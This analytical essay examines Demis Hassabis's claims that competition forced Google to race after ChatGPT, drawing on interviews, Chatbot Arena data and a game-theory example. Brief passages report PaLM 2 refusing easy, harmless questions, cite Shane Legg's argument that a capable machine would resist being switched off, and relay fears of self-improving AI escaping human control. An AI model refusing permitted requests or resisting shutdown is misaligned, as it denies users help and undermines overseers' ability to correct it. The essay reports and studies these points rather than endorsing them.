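Google's next models also cannot show whether the change was wise. By mid-October the company had published a model card for a version of Gemini 4, but Hassabis had already praised that model in his message of 5 August, and Google said its training had begun before he stepped down.

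## What Hassabis says happened and what he would have preferred

Hassabis criticised the pace of AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and continued to while running the laboratory that builds Google's models. His criticism became more detailed. In 2022 he objected to recklessness in his field, and by 2026 he was describing the kind of institution he thought should have built AGI and estimating how much longer that approach would have taken.

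### His remarks from 2022 to 2025

In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told TIME magazine, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," playing on an early Facebook motto. He compared some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Perrigo (2025) quoted both remarks in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, when he interviewed Hassabis again two and a half years later.

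This interview is valuable because it predates the release of ChatGPT, so Hassabis can't have been excusing Google's slow response to ChatGPT. DeepMind was also acting as he advised, since it had published its work on Sparrow two months earlier without releasing the chatbot. But his warning against haste doesn't show what he wanted instead.

He came closer to that in October 2024, the month he won the Nobel Prize. "I'd rather it would have stayed more of a scientific level," he said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, but added that AI had become too popular for that. He thought ChatGPT's success had left AI "overhyped in the near term", though people still underrated its long-term effects. He also said existing AI could already "revolutionize drug discovery", without waiting for AGI. That same month, Google put the team behind its chatbot under his management.

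Hassabis told Perrigo in 2025 that he saw himself as a scientist first. He said he was an entrepreneur second, mostly because business was the fastest way to do things, and an engineer third, because he wanted to make a practical difference and not only theorise in a laboratory. Perrigo also pointed out that only a few companies have enough computing power to build AGI, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit.

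Hassabis gave the best-known version of his view in a Guardian interview published on 4 August 2025 and reprinted in Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025). He said that if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer", built more systems like AlphaFold, and "maybe cured cancer or something like that".

By "it" he evidently meant AI in general, especially the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. He can't have meant that AI should stay secret, because DeepMind had made AlphaFold's predictions freely available. He immediately qualified the wish, saying "But it is what it is" and that there were benefits in letting everyone try the latest AI.

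### How an old sentence became news

Many people have since misattributed that sentence to an April 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. Abram was reading it back to Hassabis, and she introduced it as something he had told The Guardian the year before. She then described how ChatGPT had come out, Google had gone "code red" and Hassabis had ended up in charge of consumer products, and asked what had been gained and lost.

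The sentence then circulated as his reply. According to a post on Damus, a social media app, he had been asked "in a new interview" about ChatGPT and the code red. The post presented the old quotation as his answer and called it one of the most revealing any AI leader had given. Both the code red and the quotation came from Abram's question.

The post's wording shows the mistake, because it uses Abram's loose quotation of Hassabis, "I would have left AI in the lab", and not the version the Guardian printed, "we would have left it in the lab". The post also turned his "maybe" into a certainty. It claimed that with him in charge "we would've cured cancer" before ChatGPT had any users, though he had said nothing so definite in either interview.

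*AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) supports the date, since it reported the remark on 5 August 2025, the day after The Guardian published it and about eight months before Abram's interview.

The eight-month error matters because Google's position changed a good deal in that time. Hassabis expressed the wish before Gemini 3 put Google ahead of its rivals. The error also drew attention away from his reply to Abram, which was longer and more interesting than the sentence she had quoted.

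### His account of ChatGPT and the race

Hassabis told Abram that her summary was "exactly right" and matched how things had felt from the inside. He began by explaining that he and other researchers had expected to need one, two or three more breakthroughs before a machine could handle language, concepts and abstractions. To their surprise, transformers with some reinforcement learning were enough.

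He went into this further in a conversation with Stanford University's president, Jonathan Levin, which McDowell (2026) introduced when Stanford's business school published it on 18 June. They seem to have spoken some weeks earlier, because Levin asked about a remark Hassabis had made that week at a big Google event, probably its developer conference in May. Hassabis said the power of transformers was probably the only scientific development that had surprised him in 15 years. He hadn't expected a system to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. One of his theories is that human testers supply some of the missing experience. When they mark an answer right or wrong, they draw on their own knowledge of the world, and a little of it gets into the model.

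From there his account makes four claims about ChatGPT and what followed.

The first is that the leading laboratories had "fairly equivalent systems" at the time. That phrase appears in a fuller transcript of Abram's interview but not in an edited one. He had told The Guardian in 2025 that the systems were "very similar". He was comparing the underlying models, since none of the other laboratories had a product like ChatGPT that anyone could use.

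He also says that the people who built these systems knew the models hallucinated, and that it didn't occur to them that people would happily use an unreliable program to summarise a document or brainstorm. He described this to The Guardian as a lesson in how "you can be a bit too close to your own technology".

Crouse summarised the Guardian interview as saying that laboratories had held the technology back because of faults such as hallucination. That is a fair reading, but it is kinder to Google than Hassabis's own words. He admits that Google held back partly because it didn't foresee that people would want the product. In December 2022, Pichai and Dean had given their staff only the explanation that the product might do harm, speaking of trust and reputation. If Hassabis is right, part of the restraint he now misses was a mistake about demand, and would probably have ended once somebody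 noticed the mistake.

Third, Hassabis says that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research experiment and that nobody, including OpenAI, foresaw how it would spread. OpenAI likewise called it a research preview. Hassabis doesn't accuse the company of setting out to start a race. He told Abram "fair play" to OpenAI for scaling the technology up and releasing it. He had earlier told The Guardian that he was impressed that OpenAI bet everything on scale, and that perhaps a startup has to do that.

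Finally, he says everyone is now locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", in addition to the rivalry between the United States and China. At Stanford he called it a double race and said the one between companies was "pretty life or death for them". In his view, chatbots caused this by turning AI into a commercial technology that anyone with enough engineers and money could scale up.

He compared the laboratories' position to a prisoners' dilemma. For example, two companies might each be deciding whether to test a model for another six months. If both wait, both release safer products and neither loses customers to the other. But if only one waits, the other takes its customers. Whatever its rival does, each company does better by releasing early, so both test less than they would have liked. Hassabis said this gives an advantage to whoever defects, in this case by releasing early,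 even though nobody wants a catastrophe.

The comparison explains why good intentions might not be enough, provided that releasing early gives a company an advantage. It also implies that nobody in particular is to blame. In these interviews, Hassabis names no one who overruled him and describes no argument inside Google over whether to launch Bard or Gemini, though "If I'd had my way" suggests that somebody did overrule him. In his account, OpenAI released its experiment, the public loved it, and competition drove the race that followed. He described himself to Abram as a scientist first but also "a pragmatic engineer" who has to deal with the world as he finds it.

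### A CERN for AI

Hassabis names CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, when he describes what he would have preferred. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 because none of them wanted to pay for the largest machines alone, and about two dozen now share the cost according to their national income. Thousands of visiting scientists from universities around the world use its equipment, which includes the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that smashes protons together.

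CERN's scientists are unusually thorough in checking one another's work. Two teams, each with thousands of members, built separate detectors on the collider ring and analysed their data independently. In July 2012 both announced that they had found a new particle, which proved to be the Higgs boson. If only one team had seen it, physicists would have had good reason to suspect a fault in that team's detector.

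Hassabis told Abram that in his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI, carefully and rigorously, making sure they understood each step before reaching the final goal. At Stanford, he said he would have preferred to build AGI in "a research facility, perhaps like a CERN", where the best minds could criticise each other's ideas and test them properly.

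The public would have gotten useful things from AI before AGI arrived. While working on general systems, the researchers would have used some of the same methods in narrow AI, systems that each do one kind of task. His model for this is AlphaFold, which uses many of the ideas behind general systems but can only predict the structures of molecules such as proteins. He hoped that many such systems would produce cures for cancer, new materials and new sources of energy while the slower work on AGI continued.

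Hassabis would have kept only the general systems in the laboratory and released the narrow ones, or at least what scientists discovered with them. At Stanford, he pointed out that this is close to what DeepMind was doing before 2022, when it worked on general methods and turned some of them into AlphaFold. He told Abram that he is still building narrow systems of this kind. He treats it as fairly obvious that more time would have produced many more AlphaFolds, though that is a separate question.

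Hassabis told Abram that the slower path he would have preferred might have delayed AGI by a decade, or even two, which he thought sensible "given the enormity of what we're dealing with". At Stanford he said the delay would have been maybe ten years, and that he expected AGI in around 2030, give or take a year. Together, these figures imply that AGI would have arrived in around 2040 on the slower path, or 2050 with the longer delay.

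He says much less about who would run such a place. CERN belongs to governments, and their representatives approve its budget. Its founding convention bars work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Hassabis mentions none of these rules, and the publication requirement conflicts with one of his two main fears about AI. He told both Perrigo and Abram that he worries criminals or hostile states will turn it to harmful ends. Full instructions for building AGI could help them do so, unlike a physics result such as the mass of the Higgs boson. A laboratory that met his concerns would therefore have to keep much more of its work secret than CERN does.

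CERN also has little commercial competition because nobody has found a commercial use for the Higgs boson. Hassabis says AI lost that protection when chatbots became popular. A shared laboratory was still possible after that, but its founders would have had to persuade companies to stop selling a product that was making money, or governments to make them stop.

Hassabis may have had something like this in mind well before ChatGPT, when he and DeepMind's other founders were trying to get more independence from Google, though a more independent DeepMind would still have been one laboratory among several. He told Abram that the larger plan was the ideal he would have chosen 20 or 30 years ago, when he was starting out. He didn't say he had ever proposed it to other laboratories or to a government.

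### The benefits he concedes

Hassabis told Abram that the release of chatbots had "positives and negatives", and he spent a good part of his answer on the positives.

Progress has been faster, which speeds up the good uses of AI along with the rest. The public can also use systems that are perhaps only three to six months behind those inside the laboratories. The gap used to be much longer at Google, which opened Bard 22 months after presenting LaMDA. At Stanford, Hassabis said that at a recent summit in India he found AI hugely popular with young people, who saw a chance to use tools that would once have required a move to Silicon Valley.

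He also thinks people are better off meeting AI in small steps. He said going from no AGI one day to AGI the next would have been a shock to the system. He had made a similar point to The Guardian, saying that gradual exposure helped society get used to the technology and helped governments start discussing it.

Hassabis also conceded that developers can't fully understand their systems until millions of people have stress-tested them, however good the company's internal testing is. Google's experience with AI Overviews supports this. Within days of its release, users found its advice about eating rocks, despite the company's tests.

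These last two points raise problems for the path he preferred. He wanted scientists to understand each step before taking the next, in a facility that kept general systems away from the public. But if nobody can fully understand such a system until millions of people have used it, the scientists would have missed some of what they most needed to know. And if AGI had been released after twenty years of careful laboratory work, people who had used only narrow systems would have had the shock he wants to avoid.

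Hassabis could answer that the facility might have released general systems in stages, later and more cautiously than companies did. He hints at this when he says that AI could have been rolled out in many ways. A staged release would weaken both objections, but it would also make his alternative look more like a slower version of what happened. The disagreement would then be about how much slower, and he has given dates only for the arrival of AGI, not for the first public chatbot.

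### How his account has changed

In 2025, The Guardian quoted Hassabis on flaws, uses and OpenAI's gamble, but not on a race between companies, which was central to both of his interviews in the first half of 2026. He told Levin that he had worried about such a race 10 and 15 years earlier, so he may simply not have mentioned it to The Guardian, or the newspaper may not have printed it. By 2026 he also had more reason to feel the pressure, because his own laboratory was competing for chips, users and staff.

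His forecasts for AGI have also changed. In 2025 he told both TIME and The Guardian that it might be five to ten years away. In October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with The Wall Street Journal. The extra decade he would have liked is three to five times as long as the newer estimate, and one to two times as long as the 2025 one.

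That Chinese account includes nothing about keeping AI in the laboratory. Hassabis did repeat that the point of AI was to understand science, and he thought people would feel its benefits first in their health. Every one of these interviews from 2024 on covers science and medicine, and includes some version of the idea that specialised systems can deliver results before AGI arrives. At Stanford he said impatiently that there should be 20 AlphaFolds, and that the field should stop talking about curing cancer in hypothetical terms "and actually cure cancer".

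He has always described the CERN-like laboratory as something he would have liked, and in these interviews he never proposes founding one now. For the years that remain, he wants more modest measures. In 2025 he asked for international standards on how companies build and use AI. At Stanford he called for government involvement, so long as the rules could change as quickly as the technology, and said he would probably set out his own ideas later in the year. By October he was warning that lawmakers who acted before anyone understood the technology would almost certainly get it wrong, and that wrong regulation was worse than none. He had already told Levin that a rule written two years earlier would be ancient history, so his emphasis had changed more than his view. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him on a "precious window before AGI arrives",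 which makes it less clear how long he thinks governments can wait.

In November 2026, 新浪网 published a brief Chinese summary of Hassabis's conversation with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on the podcast Masters of Scale. According to *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), he wanted professional outside evaluators, and he wanted laboratories to attack each other's systems to find weaknesses and to share what they learned about safety. This would give rival companies a little of the mutual criticism he admires at CERN, without asking any of them to stop competing.

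He also told Hoffman that he worried about AI that improves itself. Mathematics, code and games have clear ways to check an answer, so a system can practise on them and get better without much help. He feared that if developers removed human review from that loop, AI could advance faster than anyone could control and become a kind of intelligence that people can't understand. In the laboratory he imagined, scientists would instead have stopped to understand each step, even if this took them twenty years.

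## Whether Google was forced to race

Hassabis says the leading laboratories had roughly equal systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that competition has since forced everyone to move fast. If so, Google was choosing to hold back its chatbots until ChatGPT's release made that a competitive disadvantage. But if Google's chatbots were worse than ChatGPT, some of its haste in 2023 was an ordinary effort to catch up.

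### How Google's models compared with ChatGPT

Nobody outside the companies could compare the systems in November 2022, because Google had not opened LaMDA or Sparrow to the public. Mustafa Suleyman said on a podcast that LaMDA was "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT" and that everyone at Google had tried it, ITPro reported. He was frustrated that Google wouldn't launch it, so he may remember it as more finished than it was. In 2023 The Decoder expected Sparrow to do about as well as ChatGPT or better, noting that its underlying model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-3 on common tests. But ChatGPT used a newer model, GPT-3.5, so that comparison was already out of date.

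Better evidence came in spring 2023 from Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models chosen at random, and votes for the better one. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced the site in *Chatbot Arena*, turned the votes into Elo ratings, best known from chess. The gap between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, so a model rated A beats a model rated B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

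LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) ranked chatbots using 27,000 votes cast from 24 April to 22 May. GPT-3.5-turbo, from the family of OpenAI models behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored 1143, and the chat-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 1042. The 101-point gap means voters would prefer GPT-3.5-turbo's answer about 64% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, scored 1225 and would beat PaLM 2 about 74% of the time.

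The gap had hardly changed in June, when LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (2023) rated the two models at 1130 and 1038. In a separate test, GPT-4 graded the models on a set of conversations and gave them 7.94 and 6.40 out of ten, although its grades may favour OpenAI's style because OpenAI made it.

Part of PaLM 2's deficit came from caution. LMSYS roughly estimated that refusals to answer explained about a fifth of its defeats. It sometimes refused easy, uncontroversial factual questions, and it wouldn't imitate a computer terminal. LMSYS acknowledged that casual voters penalize a refusal more than a subtle mistake. The ratings therefore favor a model that guesses over one from a company worried about false answers. But PaLM 2 also failed some simple reasoning problems, which caution doesn't explain.

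These votes are an imperfect test of what Hassabis said. They compare the version of PaLM 2 that Google offered to developers, not Bard itself, and they came five months after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI had already learned a good deal from its users. But PaLM 2 was newer than anything Google had in November 2022, so if it still trailed GPT-3.5, LaMDA probably would have too.

In *Chatbots put to the test in math and logic problems*, Plevris, Papazafeiropoulos and Jiménez Rios (2023) gave 30 problems, three times each, to Bard and to ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4. Half the problems had no match online, and Bard came last on these. On a cubic equation with solutions 2, 4 and 7, for example, GPT-3.5 succeeded all three times, while GPT-4 and Bard succeeded once each. The other half came from published sources, usually with solutions, and Bard came first on these.

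Thirty problems are too few for a firm ranking, but Bard may have given better answers despite being the weaker model because Google had connected it to a search engine. ChatGPT couldn't search the web, and Bard probably found some of the answers there.

The same distinction between a model and a product helps assess Hassabis's claim. A model's quality is how well it answers, but a product also has to be cheap enough to run for millions of people, answer when it should, and stay reliable when strangers use it. Cost was one reason Google put a lightweight model into Bard when it had more powerful ones. OpenAI already had a chatbot it could offer to the public.

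The first models Google offered the public did worse than OpenAI's in blind votes, and Google needed months of work to offer them. The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022* is therefore too kind to Google when it interprets Hassabis's remark to mean that the company had lacked only "nerve". Google's best models may well have matched OpenAI's in 2022, though, and nobody has published a test that rules this out.

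### A two-company example

Hassabis compares the laboratories' position to a prisoners' dilemma, but whether he is right depends on how much the companies value everyone waiting.

Suppose Google and OpenAI each have a chatbot, and each must either hold it for more testing or release it now. The table below shows invented payoffs for Google, with higher numbers being better for the company. OpenAI's payoffs mirror Google's.

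| OpenAI | Google | Google's payoff as a prisoners' dilemma | Google's payoff if waiting together is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 3 | 4 |
| Holds | Releases | 4 | 3 |
| Releases | Holds | 1 | 1 |
| Releases | Releases | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, Google does better by releasing than by holding, whatever OpenAI does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if OpenAI holds, and 2 instead of 1 if OpenAI releases. OpenAI reasons the same way, so both release and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held. Promises don't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise to hold still gains by releasing.

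If both companies cared more about avoiding an accident or a public backlash, waiting together might be worth 4 to each and releasing alone only 3. Google would then do best by matching OpenAI's choice to wait or release. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

In a stag hunt, Google's better choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to OpenAI holding. The expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p for holding and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p for releasing, so holding is better when p is more than one half. With the prisoners' dilemma numbers, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p for holding and 2 + 2p for releasing, so releasing is better by 1 however much Google trusts OpenAI.

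Trust is harder to sustain among several companies. Suppose Google has five rivals, each with an 80% chance of holding back, and a single release is enough to spoil the benefit of waiting. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Google would then do better to release, even though it has good reason to trust each rival individually.

Sebastian Mallaby, author of the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), says that DeepMind and Anthropic were both reluctant to release chatbots because of toxic and false answers, according to notes on an interview with him by Rosa Del Mar (2026). OpenAI was less reluctant, and its rivals thought its release of ChatGPT in 2022 was opportunistic and unfair. After that release, the other two laboratories' restraint did not matter much.

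Once OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's payoff was 1 for waiting and 2 for releasing under both sets of numbers, so releasing was better. Google's decision to follow is therefore no evidence that it had been in a prisoners' dilemma all along, because it would have made the same decision if it had been willing to wait for as long as everyone else did.

Google's actions before that date are more informative. In a prisoners' dilemma, a company releases its product even when its rivals are holding theirs back, yet Google refused to release its chatbot to the general public for almost three years. Its leaders evidently saw less to gain from going first than the example assumes. Google had more to lose than OpenAI and, if Hassabis is right, its leaders also underestimated the demand.

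The two companies' incentives probably differed. OpenAI had reason to release regardless of what Google did, while Google preferred to wait until OpenAI released. This supports Hassabis on one point, since Google did respond to a rival's move, but it fits less well with the idea that all the companies were equally trapped.

### What the example leaves out

The example has only two choices, hold and release, but Google had many more. It could have sent Bard to outside testers before advertising it, for example, or kept the waiting list for longer. Competition may explain why Google released a chatbot in 2023, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked the sentence about the Webb telescope, or why Google's leaders went ahead after reviewers judged Bard unready.

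The gap between 1 and 2 is also invented, and the answer depends on its size. "Forced" is a fair word if Google would have lost a large part of its search business by waiting another six months, but not if it would have suffered only some embarrassment and the loss of a few million users it could win back later. Google's executives were acting on a forecast of what chatbots might do to search, and nobody can now know what would have happened if they had waited.

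Google has since shown that it can decline to follow OpenAI. In January 2026 Hassabis was surprised by how soon OpenAI was bringing advertisements to ChatGPT, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). He said Google felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions like that". Google could afford to wait because it had plenty of cash from its other businesses, as Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) pointed out. This was an easy case, since an assistant without advertisements may attract users, but it shows that a rival's move puts pressure on Google only when Google stands to lose by ignoring it.

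The example also assumes that the companies choose only once, but real laboratories release a new model every few months and can see what their rivals did last time. Repetition can make cooperation easier, because a company that breaks an understanding can expect the others to stop honouring it. Repetition only helps if the companies can tell who broke the understanding, and outsiders can't easily see how long a laboratory tested a model before release.

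The table also includes only the companies' payoffs, so a false answer that harms a user, or a model that helps a criminal, appears in it only if the company loses money or reputation as a result. Laws can change those payoffs. If a government fined companies for releasing untested models, holding might be the better choice even for a company that trusted none of its rivals.

### Pichai's account

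In Pichai's account of the same events, Google was under much less compulsion. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, asked him at a conference in October 2025 how he had felt when OpenAI released its chatbot first. "I was excited because I knew the window had shifted," he replied, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He gave OpenAI credit and said such surprises were normal on the consumer internet. Google had been working on video search in 2006, for example, when YouTube "came out of nowhere".

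He added that in a different world Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the chatbot hadn't yet reached a level people would have accepted from Google, that it still had many problems, and that releasing it then would have carried a lot of risk.

According to OnMSFT (2023), Pichai called ChatGPT's arrival "an exciting moment" in a 2023 interview with Wired. Google was still behind then, so he didn't invent the excitement after the company recovered, though its success by October 2025 makes it easier to remember an alarming time as an exciting one. He may also have been worried, since he reassigned teams across the company within weeks of ChatGPT's arrival.

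Hassabis's "few months" is harder to accept. Google had been refusing to release the chatbot since 2020, and its executives were still discussing a limited prototype after ChatGPT came out. Google has never published a plan for a general launch in early 2023.

Some evidence from Hassabis's own laboratory supports Pichai. The Decoder, citing TIME, described a planned beta version of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow that would show sources for its answers. A beta is a trial release, so DeepMind was considering letting outsiders use the chatbot. But the report appeared after ChatGPT came out, and a trial for a limited group would have been a much smaller step than Bard.

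If Pichai is right that Google would have released a chatbot a few months after November 2022, OpenAI changed the manner of Google's launch much more than its date, since Google opened Bard to the public at roughly that time, on 21 March 2023. Hassabis's wish to keep AI in the laboratory for longer would also have failed without OpenAI, because his own employer was about to release a chatbot. If Pichai is wrong, ChatGPT made Google do something it had no firm plan to do, which is closer to Hassabis's account.

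Pichai's remark about the window suggests that ChatGPT also made it less risky for Google to release a chatbot. Before ChatGPT, a Google chatbot that made things up risked a scandal, but millions of people then showed that they would put up with such a chatbot and enjoy it. In the payoff example, this tolerance makes releasing more attractive, whereas a threat to search makes holding less attractive. Both lead to a release, but only the threat is pressure in Hassabis's sense. A company would be glad if such a threat went away, but one that had been waiting for the public to become more tolerant would not want that tolerance to disappear.

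Google's leaders probably had both reasons. The threat to search was real enough for them to reorganise the company, and the new tolerance let them launch a product they had considered too faulty. That makes Google a less reluctant competitor than Hassabis describes, although he was speaking about his own wishes, not Pichai's.

### DeepMind's part in starting the race

Hassabis helped start the race he regrets, years before ChatGPT. "We wanted to be the first company to build artificial general intelligence," he said of DeepMind in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). That goal put DeepMind in a race with anyone else who shared it. He sold the company to Google in 2014 because he thought Google's computers would help him reach the goal sooner.

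He and his co-founders also took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but started a company to build it anyway. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman, had argued in his doctoral thesis that a sufficiently capable machine would resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve its goal while off. His estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI ranged from 5% to 50%, according to a tianpan.co summary of Mallaby's book.

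The sale to Google then helped create DeepMind's main rival. Fortune reported that the sale frightened Elon Musk into starting a competing laboratory with Sam Altman. Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, support this. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December.

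Altman had a reason to stress the rivalry, because he was trying to recruit Musk, who already distrusted Google. His email also suggests that he thought somebody would build powerful AI with or without DeepMind. Still, the email is unusually good evidence of motive, because he wrote it before OpenAI existed rather than years later to explain himself. The fear lasted until at least 2017, when Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk that he shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship.

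When Fortune's interviewer suggested to Hassabis that the sale had created a "mega competitor", he spoke of "butterfly effects" and cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. He said its 2016 victory had fired the starting gun for modern AI, "including things like OpenAI", whose founders had watched the match and wanted to join in. The match may have spurred them on, but it can't be why they founded OpenAI, because they had announced the company three months before AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

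The mistake matters a little because it attributes a competitor's arrival to AlphaGo's scientific success rather than to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Other laboratories could admire AlphaGo without fearing it. OpenAI's founders were worried in 2015 because the leading AI laboratory belonged to one of the richest companies in the world.

#### How competitively Hassabis acted

Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, beginning around the time ChatGPT came out, and says Hassabis took its release as an attack. According to Rosa Del Mar, Hassabis said that rivals had "parked the tanks on our front lawn". Hassabis could veto direct quotations under his agreement with Mallaby, though Mallaby could still use what he had learned. The combative quotations in the book are fairly trustworthy because Hassabis could have removed them, but the book may leave out others.

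People saw Hassabis as a scientist and underestimated how competitive he was, according to Axios' article on the financing race. He played chess seriously as a child and sold commercial video games before founding DeepMind. In the Fortune interview, he said he was very proud of "getting the shipping culture going" at Google, meaning taking calculated risks and releasing products fast. He said Google was also trying to be rigorous about what it released, and he hoped it was getting the balance right.

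Hassabis did not sound reluctant at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 either. He said he had always been confident that Google would return to the top of the rankings. He also told Axios that commercial pressures were "actually driving the right type of behavior", because business customers wanted guarantees about safety, security and their data. A few months later he told Abram that the commercial race was the downside of ChatGPT's success.

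Hassabis could believe both, because commercial pressure works best against faults that hurt the buyer, and his main fears concern harm to everyone else. A bank that buys an AI system will complain if it leaks customers' records, so competition for the bank's business rewards security. But the bank has little reason to pay for tests of whether the system could help somebody make a weapon.

#### A reply on his behalf

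Hassabis could fairly answer that wanting to build AGI first is different from wanting to release every version as soon as possible. A laboratory with a long lead can stop and check its work without falling behind, so a cautious scientist has good reason to want to be ahead. Until 2022, DeepMind did much of what he says he would have preferred.

Hassabis also had no CERN for AI to join in 2010, and a scientist who wanted to build AGI then could hardly have waited for governments to fund such an international laboratory. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell introduced, he recalled that investors were confused by a business plan that began with solving intelligence. DeepMind's early funding totaled a couple of million dollars, and the money was running out while its first system was still losing at Pong.

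After the sale, Hassabis tried for years to put DeepMind under some form of independent oversight. The Times of India, drawing on an excerpt from Mallaby's book, says he slowly concluded that such structures fail, and that real influence over AI comes from taking part in decisions about how to use it. If he had left Google in protest in 2023, someone else would have run the merged laboratory, quite possibly someone less worried about safety.

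This is a reasonable defence of his decision to stay, but a weaker defence of the original plan, because a long lead makes the world safer only if nobody else tries to close it. OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind's lead, didn't trust its owner, and started a competitor. Hassabis may have been the right person to be ahead, but his rivals couldn't verify that, and the ethics board gave them little reassurance because Google never named its members.

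Anyone can also make the argument about being in the room. Altman reasoned in 2015 that powerful AI was coming anyway and that somebody other than Google should build it first. Hassabis can say that the race is happening anyway and that it is better to have a careful scientist in it. Each argument may be sincere, and even correct, but when people act on both, there are more competitors. Accepting the argument from Hassabis but not from Altman requires believing that Hassabis would behave better, and his record in the race is mixed.

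### Whether one company can slow down

Three years after ChatGPT's release put Google under competitive pressure, Google put OpenAI under similar pressure. Altman declared a code red in a memo to employees on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) describes the memo, which The Information first reported. OpenAI would put more of its resources into ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. It also planned to release a new reasoning model the following week.

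OpenAI was still far ahead in users. ChatGPT had 800 million a week, while Gemini had 650 million a month, a much easier number to reach. Yet OpenAI's leaders reacted to a strong competitor much as Google's had. Being ahead evidently doesn't remove the pressure to race, at least when the lead is this short. That undermines the hope that a careful company could get ahead and then use its lead to slow down.

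The episode also shows that Google put pressure on its competitors as well as responding to it. Gemini 3 came from Hassabis's laboratory, and its success made OpenAI hurry. Holding Bard back in March 2023 would have done little to delay OpenAI, which released GPT-4 a week before Bard opened to the public. By late 2025, however, Google was strong enough that its own releases could make competitors move faster.

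#### The conditions Hassabis sets

Hassabis has said for some time that he would accept a slower pace if others did too. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that AI is harder to keep safe the more its development becomes a race, and that rules only work when most nations agree to them. He was not hopeful, citing the world's difficulties with climate change.

He was more specific at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the World Economic Forum published. He wanted international minimum safety standards for releasing AI, and thought it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting" so that society could adjust, though he said this would take some coordination. A slightly slower pace, by itself, is a much smaller request than the extra decade he told Abram he would have liked.

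Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer forecast for AGI to his own. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, replied that he could just slow down. Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. That would leave the competition between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident" the two of them could work out.

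This was an unusually direct offer from one competitor to another, but it depended on a government policy that neither man controlled. It also left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and a pact between two laboratories would do little if the others kept going. Hassabis said in May that he was discussing possible safety measures with the leaders of other top laboratories, but Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he declined to give specifics.

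Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. His reasoning applies the prisoners' dilemma to countries and assumes that the other side will release. If China's leaders assume the same about the United States, neither side will learn whether the other would have been willing to wait.

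#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT came out, Anthropic slowed down unilaterally. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on making AI more capable.

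Ten months earlier, Amodei had explained why he couldn't slow down, but he was talking about stretching one or two years into five or ten, which is very different from waiting six weeks. The decision to wait shows that a company in the middle of the race can choose to pause for a while. Google had the same kind of choice in early 2023, when it was richer than Anthropic and already had a profitable business.

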